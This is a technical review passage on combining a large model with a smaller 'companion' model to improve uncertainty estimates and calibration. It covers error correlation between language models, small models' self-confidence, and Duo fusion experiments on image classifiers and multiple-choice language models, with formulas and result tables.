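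Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, as well as more overlap between models of similar size. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. A small companion from another developer, with a different architecture, should therefore share fewer errors with a large base model than a second large model would.

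Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide the most direct evidence on pairs of strong and weak models. They asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Six frontier models from four providers averaged 89% accuracy, and five open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters averaged 66%. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small one. With a correlation that low, almost any second model with some skill of its own would add information.

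Part of the difference comes from the correlation measure itself. When one model is wrong 11% of the time and another 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.49, even if every error the better model makes is shared by the other. The small judges were also closer to guessing, and random errors don't correlate with another model's errors. Even so, the correlation of 0.07 is far below the maximum of about 0.49.

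Adding the five small judges to the six frontier judges raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, even though every judge had an equal vote. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, the highest of any group tested. But on the first dataset, a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate. Weaker models can therefore add independent evidence, but choosing better models can help more, particularly if the vote ignores differences in skill.

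Hossain and colleagues also show that an average correlation can be misleading. In one experiment, they changed the reference labels so that errors were concentrated in a group of judges with a shared bias. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which suggests more independence, but majority decisions became less reliable. The two-signal formula has the same weakness because it assumes the same r for every question. A companion could look independent overall and still share the base model's errors on one important type of question.

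Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to find models that fail differently without using labelled test questions. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file compressor saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately, after correcting for the mix of characters. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared wrong answers exceeded chance by 0.167, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, for the most similar pairs, and still by 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the responses didn't predict shared errors in this way. They have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a combined system.

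A model is especially likely to miss its own errors, which weakens the case for asking the base model to check its own work. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small vision-language models, which take both images and text, on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. Adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for all six models when the answer was their own. A verifier that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70–90% of its own.

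Hiding the proposed answer did little to help. When the models solved the same questions again without seeing it, their answers matched or were compatible with the original error 79% of the time. A separate companion avoids this self-preference, though the effect may be weaker outside the small models and difficult images tested here. All six models were of broadly similar size, so these results don't establish whether the companion can be smaller than the base model.

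### Whether small models know when they are wrong

A companion's confidence is useful only if it is related to correctness, and the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether this holds for small models. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered and then judged its own answers, and the confidence score came from the probabilities of its judgment. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral-3-3B, but it wasn't consistently better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. With the best of nine scoring methods for each model, Ministral-3-3B had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on MMLU (0.72 against 0.62) and on medical exam questions (0.74 against 0.67). GPT-4.1 had the higher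 AUROC on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (0.71 against 0.62).

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found that small models overestimated their success more than a larger one did on terminal tasks, in which a model completes a job on a computer by typing commands. Each model stated its probability of success before starting. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On one task from a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times.

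Both studies included Qwen3.5-9B, so the choice of small models doesn't fully explain their conflicting results. Kapikiran and colleagues measured ranking, while Suvarna and colleagues measured overconfidence, which is usually easier to correct.

Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models, but these scores depend on the models' success rates as well as on the quality of their estimates. If the researchers scored each attempt separately, always predicting a model's overall success rate would score about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the small models, so none of the three models' estimates did better than a constant prediction.

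The tasks also differ. Judging a short existing answer is probably easier than predicting the outcome of a long series of commands, where success depends on steps the model hasn't yet planned. Kapikiran and colleagues took confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Suvarna and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, which may be a cruder measure.

AUROC is hard to compare between models because each model ranks a different set of answers. A weak model makes more simple mistakes, which may be easier to spot than a strong model's subtle errors. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the results also inflates every model's AUROC.

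A large model's confidence can predict correctness less well than a smaller model's, even when their accuracy is similar. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured confidence by how often a model repeats its answer over 50 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 48% of questions and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 52%. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often, but the rank correlation between repetition and correctness was 0.20, compared with 0.35 for mini. On questions where GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, it was wrong on 48%. The smallest model in the family, GPT-4.1 nano, had a correlation of only 0.21, so smaller models don't always do better on this measure.

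These self-assessments are indirect evidence about companions, which judge another model's answers. Suvarna and colleagues ran a separate experiment that is closer to this use. Each model scored the same 32 attempts at a task, and the researchers kept the attempt with the highest score. When Qwen3.5-9B made the attempts, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. The small models' choices succeeded 54–55% of the time, and GLM-5.2's succeeded 65%. When Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2 made the attempts, the small models achieved 22–47% of the possible improvement over random choice, and GLM-5.2 achieved 52–74%. The small models were clearly worse judges than GLM-5.2, but their scores still helped identify successful attempts.

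## Image classifiers paired with a smaller classifier

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small image classifier can take the place of a second large one. They paired classifiers of very different sizes, whereas earlier studies had combined classifiers of different designs but similar accuracy. In some of the most unequal pairs, the smaller model was a tenth of the larger model's size and about 80% as accurate, yet it still improved the larger model's uncertainty estimates.

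### Building a Duo

An operator starts with a large classifier that works well enough to use on its own, and downloads a much smaller pre-trained one. The operator fine-tunes each model separately on the same task, so that both choose among the same classes. Both models then process a validation set, a collection of labelled images held back from training, and the operator saves their logits. The last step is to choose the two fusion weights. The Duo's logits for an image are

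$$z_{\text{Duo}} = w_{\text{base}}\, z_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{comp}}\, z_{\text{comp}}$$

and the weights are the pair that gives the lowest NLL on the N validation images:

$$\min_{w_{\text{base}},\, w_{\text{comp}}} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{Duo}}^{(i)})\bigr]_{y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct class of image i. As with temperature scaling, the fit is a convex problem that an optimiser solves easily. The same two weights apply to every image. For a new image, the Duo computes its answer and confidence from the combined logits, just as a single model does from its own logits.

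Zhou and colleagues call the weights temperatures, which is confusing because the weights multiply the logits, while a temperature normally divides them. Doubling a weight makes that model's contribution more confident. Akturk and colleagues describe each weight as an inverse temperature, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 2. They also require both weights to be zero or more, which rules out subtracting the companion's logits.

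The weights don't have to add up to one, so a single fit sets both the companion's share and the overall level of confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on deep ensembles in which calibrating the members before averaging gave worse NLL and Brier scores than calibrating the combined output. One reason is that averaging halves the evidence, as described in the previous section, so an average of calibrated logits is underconfident when the models are partly independent.

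### Three images worked by hand

Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier labels each image as deer, boar or fox, and the fitted weights are 0.8 for the base model and 0.4 for the companion. The table lists each model's logits for the three animals, in that order, on images A, B and C. The base model answers "deer" for all three images, which is right for A and C but wrong for B.

| Image | True animal | Base logits | Companion logits | Duo logits | Base confidence | Duo confidence |
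|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deer | 4, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 4.0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B | boar | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 4.0, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| C | deer | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0 | 1.6, 1.4, 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

For image B, the Duo's logit for deer is 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.0, and its logit for boar is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. The answer is still "deer", which is wrong, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.89, below that of the correct answer to image A. Adjusting the base model's temperature could not have put B below A, because deer leads each of the other animals by more in image B than in image A, which makes the base model more confident about B at every temperature.

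Image C shows the risk when the companion is wrong, as the Duo's confidence in the correct answer drops from 0.67 to 0.49. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined logits would be 1.0 for deer and 1.25 for boar, so the companion would have changed the correct answer, deer, to boar.

Compared with the base model alone, image B's contribution to the NLL falls from 4.02 to 2.51, because the true animal, boar, gets more probability. Image C's contribution rises from 0.41 to 0.70. Giving the companion more weight helps on images like B and hurts on images like C. The fit balances these effects over the whole validation set, so the best weight depends on how common each kind of image is and how confident the companion is on each.

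### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues paired each of four base models with every companion model and tested the pairs on up to five image datasets. Of the base models, ConvNeXt-Base and SwinV2-Base were trained on ImageNet, EfficientNet-V2-L on a larger version of ImageNet, and CLIP ViT-B on LAION-2B, a much larger collection of captioned images. The companions came from about ten families of smaller or older classifiers, such as ResNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet, in several sizes.

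| Test set | Contents | Images used to fit the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | About 2,500 from ImageNet |
| ImageNet V2 | A later reproduction of ImageNet, on which classifiers do worse | The same 2,500 |
| Caltech 256 | Photographs in 256 object classes and one class for clutter | About 4,600 from Caltech 256 |
| iWildCam | Photographs of 182 classes of animals from automatic cameras | 7,315 from iWildCam |
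| iWildCam-OOD | Photographs from cameras in other locations | The same 7,315 |

The models needed no fine-tuning on ImageNet, because all of them had finished their pre-training on it. The 2,500 validation images are only two or three per class, which is far too few to fit a correction with a separate weight for every pair of classes but plenty to fit one with two weights.

On Caltech 256, the researchers first trained only each model's last layer for 8 passes through the training images, then the whole network for another 20. On iWildCam, they used 5 and 10 passes. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by random search, using the same validation images that they used to fit the fusion weights. This reuse could make the weights look slightly better than they are, although fitting only two numbers leaves little room for overfitting.

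Because the base model and its companion were both trained on ImageNet, they probably share more errors than two models trained on separate data would. This makes the test harder in one respect, since the gains had to come from differences in design, size and earlier training. A companion trained on different images might give larger gains.

Each base model was also temperature-scaled before the comparison. This is the right baseline because using an unscaled model would have credited the companion with corrections that can be made by fitting a single number.

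### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The smallest companions did not improve accuracy and occasionally lowered it slightly. Above a FLOPs balance of about 10%, Duos were consistently more accurate than the base model on all the datasets. Macro F1 followed the same pattern on iWildCam, where some animals are far more common than others. This score combines missed animals and false identifications and counts every class equally.

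Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved even when the companion added almost no compute. Zhou and colleagues write that Duos always had a higher AUROC than the base model, but in the caption to their results they write "almost all cases". Larger companions, which used more compute, did not improve AUROC more than tiny ones.

They don't explain this pattern, but two effects could contribute. First, a larger companion is more accurate but probably shares more of the base model's errors, as Kim and colleagues found for language models of similar size. Second, it corrects some of the base model's mistakes. If it mostly corrects low-confidence mistakes, those that remain are mostly high-confidence ones, which are harder to rank below correct answers.

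Selective prediction improved at every level of compute. AURC fell substantially and SAC@98 rose, so an operator who requires 98% accuracy could let the system classify more of the images. Small companions were enough to produce these gains, even though both measures also depend on accuracy.

ECE barely changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling, which had already made the base models fairly well calibrated, rather than to a failure of Duos. Their explanation is reasonable, and it implies that an operator who only needs confidence to match accuracy on average has little reason to add a companion to an image classifier.

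Zhou and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 10–15% for 10–20% more compute. Their summary chart measures improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and the 10–15% appears to use the same scale. If so, the gains are useful but leave most of the errors in place. A 10% improvement would raise an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.865, and ConvNeXt-Base's ImageNet accuracy from 84.1% to about 85.7%.

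An effect of this size is plausible given the two-signal model in the previous section. In that model, adding a weak second signal closed 20% of the gap to a perfect AUROC when the signals were uncorrelated and 5% when their correlation was 0.3.

The published spread in these improvements comes from using different base models and companions. It doesn't show how much the improvement from one pair would vary if both models were retrained, which matters to an operator who will train only one pair.

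### Testing the weights and the source of the gain

In one of two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with 0.5 and 0.5, as in an ordinary two-member ensemble. Very unequal pairs did significantly worse than the base model alone. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes the answers, so the loss of accuracy came from giving the companion too much weight relative to the base model. In their conference slides, they describe the danger as the small model "messing up" the large one.

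The other ablation tested whether Duos rank answers better or merely give better answers. It kept every answer from the base model and used the Duo only for uncertainty. The confidence in each answer was the probability the Duo gave it. If the Duo gave a different class the highest probability, the base model's answer received a low confidence and moved down the ranking.

The answers are identical to the base model's, so any gain in AUROC must come from a better ranking of the images by uncertainty. The gain was comparable to that of the full Duo. AURC also improved when the companion was small, and SAC@98 was almost always as good as with the full Duo. Because accuracy did not change, these results are the strongest evidence in the study that a less accurate model can improve a more accurate one's uncertainty estimates.

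This version could also suit a hospital that has validated a large classifier and doesn't want a second model to change its diagnoses, but could use the companion to decide which scans a doctor should check. A poor companion could then affect which scans go to the doctor, but not the base model's accuracy. The hospital would give up the extra accuracy that companions above a 10% balance would bring.

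### The learned weights

On Caltech 256, the fit gave the base model up to seven times as much weight as the smallest companions. The weights became more even as the companions grew. The two-signal model would predict this if larger companions were more informative, although larger companions probably also overlap more with the base model, which would make the weights less even.

Each model's influence depends on the scale of its logits as well as its weight, so a weight ratio of 7 to 1 doesn't necessarily give the base model seven times as much influence. If one model's logits are typically twice as large as the other's, it needs only half the weight to have the same effect. Akturk and colleagues show that temperature-scaling the models before fusing them doesn't change the best achievable Duo, because the fusion weights can compensate for the temperatures. It does change the weights, so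 weight ratios are comparable between pairs only if the logits are on similar scales.

Even at a ratio of 7 to 1, the companion has an eighth of the total weight. None of the companions on Caltech 256 was so poor that the fitted weights excluded it. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about weak companions than about useless ones, for which the method has a separate safeguard.

### Whether a useless companion is harmless

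Zhou and colleagues argue that fitting the weights protects against a bad companion model. If the small model doesn't help, the optimiser can set its weight to zero and recover the base model. They add that a companion weight above zero implies a benefit, because the weights are fitted to lower the NLL on the validation set.

On the validation set, the best pair of weights is mathematically almost guaranteed to have an NLL no higher than that of the base model with temperature scaling alone. This is because the possible pairs include those with a companion weight of zero, which are equivalent to the base model at different temperatures. The guarantee covers only NLL on the images used for fitting, so the pair could still do worse on new images or other metrics.

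Overfitting is the least serious problem. A useless smaller classifier will usually get a small non-zero weight by chance. Under standard large-sample theory, fitting one unnecessary weight on N validation images raises the expected NLL on new images of the same kind by about 1/(2N). The increase is a negligible 0.0002 with 2,500 validation images, but about 0.01 with 50, which could cancel a small gain.

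A lower NLL also doesn't guarantee an improvement in the metric an operator cares about. The slight accuracy losses with the smallest companions came from weights that had lowered the validation NLL or left it no worse. An operator who cares mainly about accuracy or coverage at 98% should measure that on held-out images before adding a companion.

The most serious risk is that new images differ from the validation set. The weights are fixed after fitting, so the companion keeps the same weight even if it performs much worse on the new images. In the two-signal model, with separations of 1.5 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weights raise AUROC from 0.856 for the larger model alone to 0.863. If the companion's signal then became worthless and everything else stayed the same, AUROC would fall to 0.829, and the loss relative to the larger model alone would be about four times the original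 gain. The gain would disappear if the companion's own AUROC fell from 0.71 to about 0.67.

The results on ImageNet V2 and iWildCam-OOD are reassuring on this point, because Duos still improved on their base models even though the weights were set using the original kind of image. But in each test, the base model and the companion were tested on the same moderate change, and neither had been specially prepared for it. A change that affects mainly the companion would be a harder test. For example, CLIP ViT-B might recognise drawings or night-time images because of its broad pre-training, while a small companion trained only on ImageNet might not.

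The safeguard therefore works well for choosing a companion, but it doesn't monitor one already in use. An operator who expects the images to change could label a few hundred new ones from time to time and refit the weights without retraining either model. If the companion has stopped being useful, its weight should then fall towards zero.

### Adding a companion to a model soup

A model soup is another way to benefit from several fine-tuned models without running all of them. It averages the models' corresponding weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, to make one new model of the same size. A soup therefore takes no more compute per image than a single model.

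Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch normally produces a useless network, because similar functions can end up in different places in each. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy can be averaged because they tend to stay in the same low-loss region of weight space. This similarity also makes them poor ensemble members.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of ConvNeXt-Base on Caltech 256 from the same starting point, each with different training settings. They combined five of them into a greedy soup, which adds a model to the average only if it improves results on the validation set. The soup did better than a standard single model on accuracy, AURC and SAC@98, and using it as the base model of a Duo improved the results further.

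The soup took 32 training runs but needs no extra compute to process a new image, while a Duo's companion takes one smaller set of training runs and adds some compute for every image. An operator with a fixed limit on compute per image would therefore make a soup first. The result suggests that the companion contributes something that averaging similar models doesn't, as one would expect from a model with a different design. This is weaker evidence than the main experiments because it comes from one base architecture and one dataset.

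### Missing comparisons

The experiments show that a base model performs better with a companion than without one. The May 2025 version of the paper doesn't include the comparisons needed to tell whether adding a companion is the best use of 10–20% more compute.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a Duo offers similar improvements to a deep ensemble much more efficiently, but they report no measurements of a deep ensemble. Without results for an ensemble of the same base model, we can't tell how much of an ensemble's gain a companion provides. The nearest substitute is the pairs with the largest companions. They ranked answers no better than the pairs with tiny companions, which suggests that a second large model would add little to AUROC. But those companions had different designs from the base model, and ensembles often have five members instead of two.

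Zhou and colleagues also did not compare Duos with a base model that is 10–20% larger. They found that accuracy rose strongly with model size, so a slightly bigger classifier might provide part of a Duo's gain. Two of their models allow a rough estimate. ConvNeXt-Base uses 9.4 times as many FLOPs as the small RegNet and is 4.4 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. If each equal percentage increase in FLOPs raised accuracy by the same number of points, 11% more FLOPs would add about 0.2 points, well below the 1.6 points needed to close 10% of the gap to a perfect score. But the two models come from different families, and the estimate covers accuracy, not uncertainty. An operator may also find no pre-trained model of the right size, since developers release most families in a few widely spaced sizes, and a companion can fill the gap between them.

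A third missing comparison is with methods that run extra models only when needed. Xia and Bouganis (2023) study ensembles that stop after the first member for most inputs and continue only for borderline ones, in *Window Based Early Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*. Running a second model as large as the base model on 15% of images would increase average compute by 15%, about as much as running a companion on all of them. This could be a strong alternative for selective prediction, because only images near the operator's confidence threshold need the second model. However, it would miss confident errors like image B in the example, because the base model's confidence of 0.98 would probably be far above the threshold.

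Shallow ensembles are an alternative that uses even less compute. They copy only the last layer or layers of a network and average the copies' outputs. Zhou and colleagues say shallow ensembles have weaker and less consistent benefits than deep ensembles, but do not test them against Duos.

### Segmentation, regression and detection

Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on classification. They list segmentation, regression and language as future work, and Akturk and colleagues have since applied the method to language models. How easily it would transfer to other image tasks depends on what the models output.

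Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is the closest to classification. Each model produces logits for each pixel, so a Duo could add them pixel by pixel as long as both models use the same classes and resolution. Fitting the weights would need more care because neighbouring pixels usually have the same label and the same errors, so a million pixels from ten images contain much less information than a million separate photographs.

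Object detection adds a step because each model predicts its own boxes around objects. The operator would have to match the smaller model's boxes to the larger model's before combining scores, and decide how to handle a box that only one model predicted.

Regression, in which a model predicts a quantity such as a distance or an age, poses a deeper problem. There are no logits to add. Suppose each model instead predicts a normal distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The equivalent of a Duo multiplies the two distributions after raising each to the power of its weight, which gives another normal distribution with

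$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{w_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{w_2}{\sigma_2^2}$$

This formula doesn't use the models' predictions. If the base model predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the companion has a standard deviation of 3, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 give a combined standard deviation of 2.02 whether the companion predicts 10 or 16. The combined prediction moves from 10 to 11.1, but the disagreement doesn't increase the uncertainty. In classification, disagreement moves the base model's errors down the ranking, so translating the method directly to regression would lose its main advantage.

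Averaging the two distributions instead of multiplying them would avoid this. With two-thirds of the weight on the base model, the combined standard deviation would be 2.4 when both models predict 10, and 3.7 when the companion predicts 16 instead. A regression Duo would therefore probably need a different way of combining the models, even if it kept the small companion and the few fitted weights.

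## Language models answering multiple-choice questions, paired with a smaller one

Akturk and colleagues applied the Duo method to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. On all six question sets, adding a companion lowered the base model's NLL and barely changed its accuracy. Most of the improvement over the original model came from temperature scaling, which needs no companion. In the main experiment, the companion lowered the remaining NLL by 2–15% and added about 22% to the compute.

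### Turning a language model into a classifier

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a logit to every possible next token. Akturk and colleagues end each prompt where the answer letter should appear and keep only the logits for the available letters, usually A to D. The model then works like an image classifier with four or five classes. The two models in a Duo must choose from the same letters, but they can come from different developers and split text into tokens differently.

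The main experiment pairs two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, a base model with 7 billion parameters and a companion with 1.5 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each question set with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction, called an adapter, is the product of two smaller matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds and report averages.

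Fine-tuning made the base model extremely overconfident. On CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the median gap between the correct option's logit and the strongest wrong option's was 22.1. A gap that size corresponds to odds of about four billion to one, but the model got 15% of the questions wrong.

Long training probably explains much of this overconfidence. On ARC-C, 10,080 training steps of four questions each amount to about 36 passes through roughly 1,100 questions. On RACE, a reading-comprehension set with about 88,000 training questions, the same number of steps covers less than half of them, and the overconfidence was much milder. The large falls in NLL in the next table therefore depend partly on how long the researchers trained the base model.

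### What the companion adds to temperature scaling

| Question set | NLL, base model | NLL, temperature-scaled | NLL, with companion | Share of the drop due to scaling | Companion's further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (difficult science) | 2.075 | 0.496 | 0.469 | 98% | 5% |
| ARC-E (easier science) | 0.655 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 95% | 12% |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 2.557 | 0.525 | 0.473 | 98% | 10% |
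| OBQA (elementary science) | 0.990 | 0.357 | 0.302 | 92% | 15% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.340 | 0.268 | 0.262 | 92% | 2% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.167 | 90% | 9% |

Akturk and colleagues highlight that the Duo's NLL on ARC-C is 78% lower than the base model's. They also report that temperature scaling alone, which fits one number and takes almost no compute, lowers it by 76%. A reader who sees only the first figure could credit the smaller model with a reduction that is mostly achievable without it.

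The smaller model helped most on OBQA, where it lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.357 to 0.302. This means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct option rose from about 70% to 74%. On RACE, that mean rose only from 76.5% to 77.0%.

The researchers fitted the weights on separate validation questions, so the improvement on all six test sets is evidence that the smaller model adds information that no rescaling of the base model could provide. The gain on RACE was about as large as the variation between seeds. But both methods used the same base model for each seed, so the difference between their scores probably varies less across seeds than either score does.

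The results for ECE are less clear. ECE fell on five datasets, for example from 3.1% to 1.9% on SciQ, and rose from 2.7% to 2.8% on RACE. On ARC-C it fell by about half a percentage point, but the Duo's ECE there had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds.

### Changed and unchanged answers

The companion was much less accurate than the base model, for example 72% against 87% on ARC-C, but the Duo changed only 0.5–2.1% of the answers, which limited any harm. On CSQA, where it changed the most, 1.2% of all answers went from wrong to right and 0.8% from right to wrong. On RACE, slightly more answers went from right to wrong than the reverse.

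Between 89% and 104% of the Duo's NLL improvement over the temperature-scaled base model came from questions on which the answer stayed the same. The share exceeds 100% on RACE because the changed answers there made the NLL worse. So the companion helped almost entirely by adjusting confidence. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers when they kept all of the base model's answers and used the Duo only for uncertainty.

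Akturk and colleagues also separate the questions that the base model answered correctly from those it got wrong. On CSQA, using one seed, the Duo raised the NLL on the correctly answered questions from 0.003 to 0.121 and lowered it on the others from 17.7 to 2.6. The base model's average confidence in its wrong answers had been about 98%, and NLL penalises confident mistakes so heavily that lowering confidence everywhere improved the overall NLL.

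This split is weak evidence of the smaller model's effect, because it compares the Duo with the base model before temperature scaling, and temperature scaling alone would produce the same pattern. The comparison of changed and unchanged answers is better evidence because it uses the temperature-scaled model as the baseline.

### Other pairs of models

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Qwen2 companion and with a base model from Meta's Llama family. The compute figures for these extra pairs are estimates based on the models' parameter counts.

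| Base model | Companion | Extra compute | Reduction in NLL beyond temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | 22% | 2–15% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-0.5B | about 7% | 1–6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | about 15% | 2–9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-1.5B | about 20% | 7–20% |

The Duo had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled base model in all 24 comparisons (four pairs on six question sets) and a lower ECE in 22. In the two exceptions, RACE with the first pair and ARC-C with the third, the difference in ECE was well within the variation between seeds. The results aren't independent, because the pairs share base models and companions, but they show that the gain isn't specific to one pair.

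The 0.5-billion-parameter companion provided about 30–50% of the larger companion's gain over temperature scaling, with about a third of the extra compute. Its gain per FLOP is therefore at least as large, although the total gain is modest.

Even a very weak companion model helped. Llama-3.2-1B had only 52% accuracy on ARC-C, compared with the larger base model's 80%, but adding it still lowered the NLL from 0.721 to 0.701.

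Replacing the Llama-3.2-1B companion with Qwen2-1.5B improved the NLL on every set and lowered it to 0.633 on ARC-C. This would be expected if models from different families share fewer errors. However, the Qwen companion is also about 50% larger and 19 percentage points more accurate on ARC-C, and Akturk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of family from that of size. Pairing the Llama base model with Qwen2-0.5B would have been a useful test, because Qwen2-0.5B is from a different family but smaller than Llama-3.2-1B. Akturk and colleagues had already fine-tuned both models, so fitting the weights would have taken seconds.

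The same Qwen2-1.5B companion also helped the Llama base model more than it helped Qwen2-7B on all six sets. The difference in model family could again explain this, but so could the companion being closer in quality to the Llama base model, which was less accurate than Qwen2-7B.

The choice of base model mattered more than the companion. On five of the six sets, Llama-3.1-8B with its better companion still had a higher NLL than Qwen2-7B with only temperature scaling.

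### Equal weights and fewer labels

Fixing both weights at 0.5 gave an NLL of 1.442 on ARC-C, about three times the fitted Duo's 0.469. It also made the answers less accurate than the base model's on four of the six sets. But this test removes both the correction for overconfidence and the freedom to give the companion less influence, so it can't separate their effects.

A further experiment separates them. The researchers gave both models the same weight but fitted its size, which corrects the overall confidence.

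| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | CSQA | OBQA | RACE | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights fixed at 0.5 | 1.442 | 0.459 | 1.489 | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.236 |
| Base model alone, temperature-scaled | 0.496 | 0.213 | 0.525 | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.183 |
| One fitted weight for both models | 0.513 | 0.216 | 0.486 | 0.309 | 0.281 | 0.173 |
| Separate fitted weights (Duo) | 0.469 | 0.188 | 0.473 | 0.302 | 0.262 | 0.167 |

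Fixed weights hurt results mainly because they left the overconfidence uncorrected. With one fitted weight, the companion helped on CSQA, OBQA and SciQ but gave a worse NLL than temperature scaling on the other three sets. Separate weights were better on all six. On ARC-C, the fit gave the base model a weight of 0.162, equivalent to a temperature of about 6, and the companion a weight of 0.046. On CSQA, where equal weighting did relatively well, the weights were closer, at 0.120 and 0.071.

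Fitting the two weights on the test questions, which a real operator can't do, would have lowered the NLL by at most another 0.004. Any large further gain would therefore need a different way of combining the models, such as weights that vary with the question.

The Duo needs few labels (see the section on compute), but even a small rise in NLL can cancel much of the companion's gain over temperature scaling. On ARC-E, fitting the weights on a fifth of the validation set raised the NLL from 0.188 to 0.196, which cancelled about a third of that gain. On SciQ, it cancelled about a quarter. These fractions are somewhat too high, because a temperature fitted on fewer labels would also do slightly worse.

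### The rival methods

Akturk and colleagues compare the Duo with three methods that estimate the uncertainty of a fine-tuned language model without a second model.

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), starts from a trained adapter. It uses a normal distribution to estimate how far the adapter's weights could move without making the training answers much less likely. For each new question, it calculates how much such changes would affect the logits. It then samples many sets of logits from the resulting distribution, converts them to probabilities and averages those. If small changes to the adapter would change the answer, the averaged confidence falls. The method doesn't need a labelled validation set, but for each question it has to compute the derivatives of every option's logit in addition to the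 normal pass through the model.

*BLoB* (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) includes uncertainty in training by learning an average and a spread for each weight in one of the adapter's two matrices. To answer a question, it draws several random versions of the adapter, runs the model with each and averages the probabilities. With the default of ten versions, this takes about ten times the compute of a single model.

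IB-EDL requires the least compute of the three, since it needs one pass and adds less than 2% to the compute. The method, from *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each option. An option's probability is its evidence plus one, divided by the sum of these values for all options. With evidence of 7, 1, 0 and 0, the values are 8, 2, 1 and 1, so the first option gets a probability of 8/12, or 0.67. With no evidence, every option gets 0.25. Training tends to push the evidence too high, so IB-EDL adds random noise during training and penalises large evidence values.

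The table shows the NLL of each method with Qwen2-7B as the base model.

| Method | Compute (base = 1) | ARC-C | ARC-E | CSQA | OBQA | RACE | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.496 | 0.213 | 0.525 | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.183 |
| IB-EDL | under 1.02 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.556 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 0.205 |
| Duo | 1.22 | 0.469 | 0.188 | 0.473 | 0.302 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
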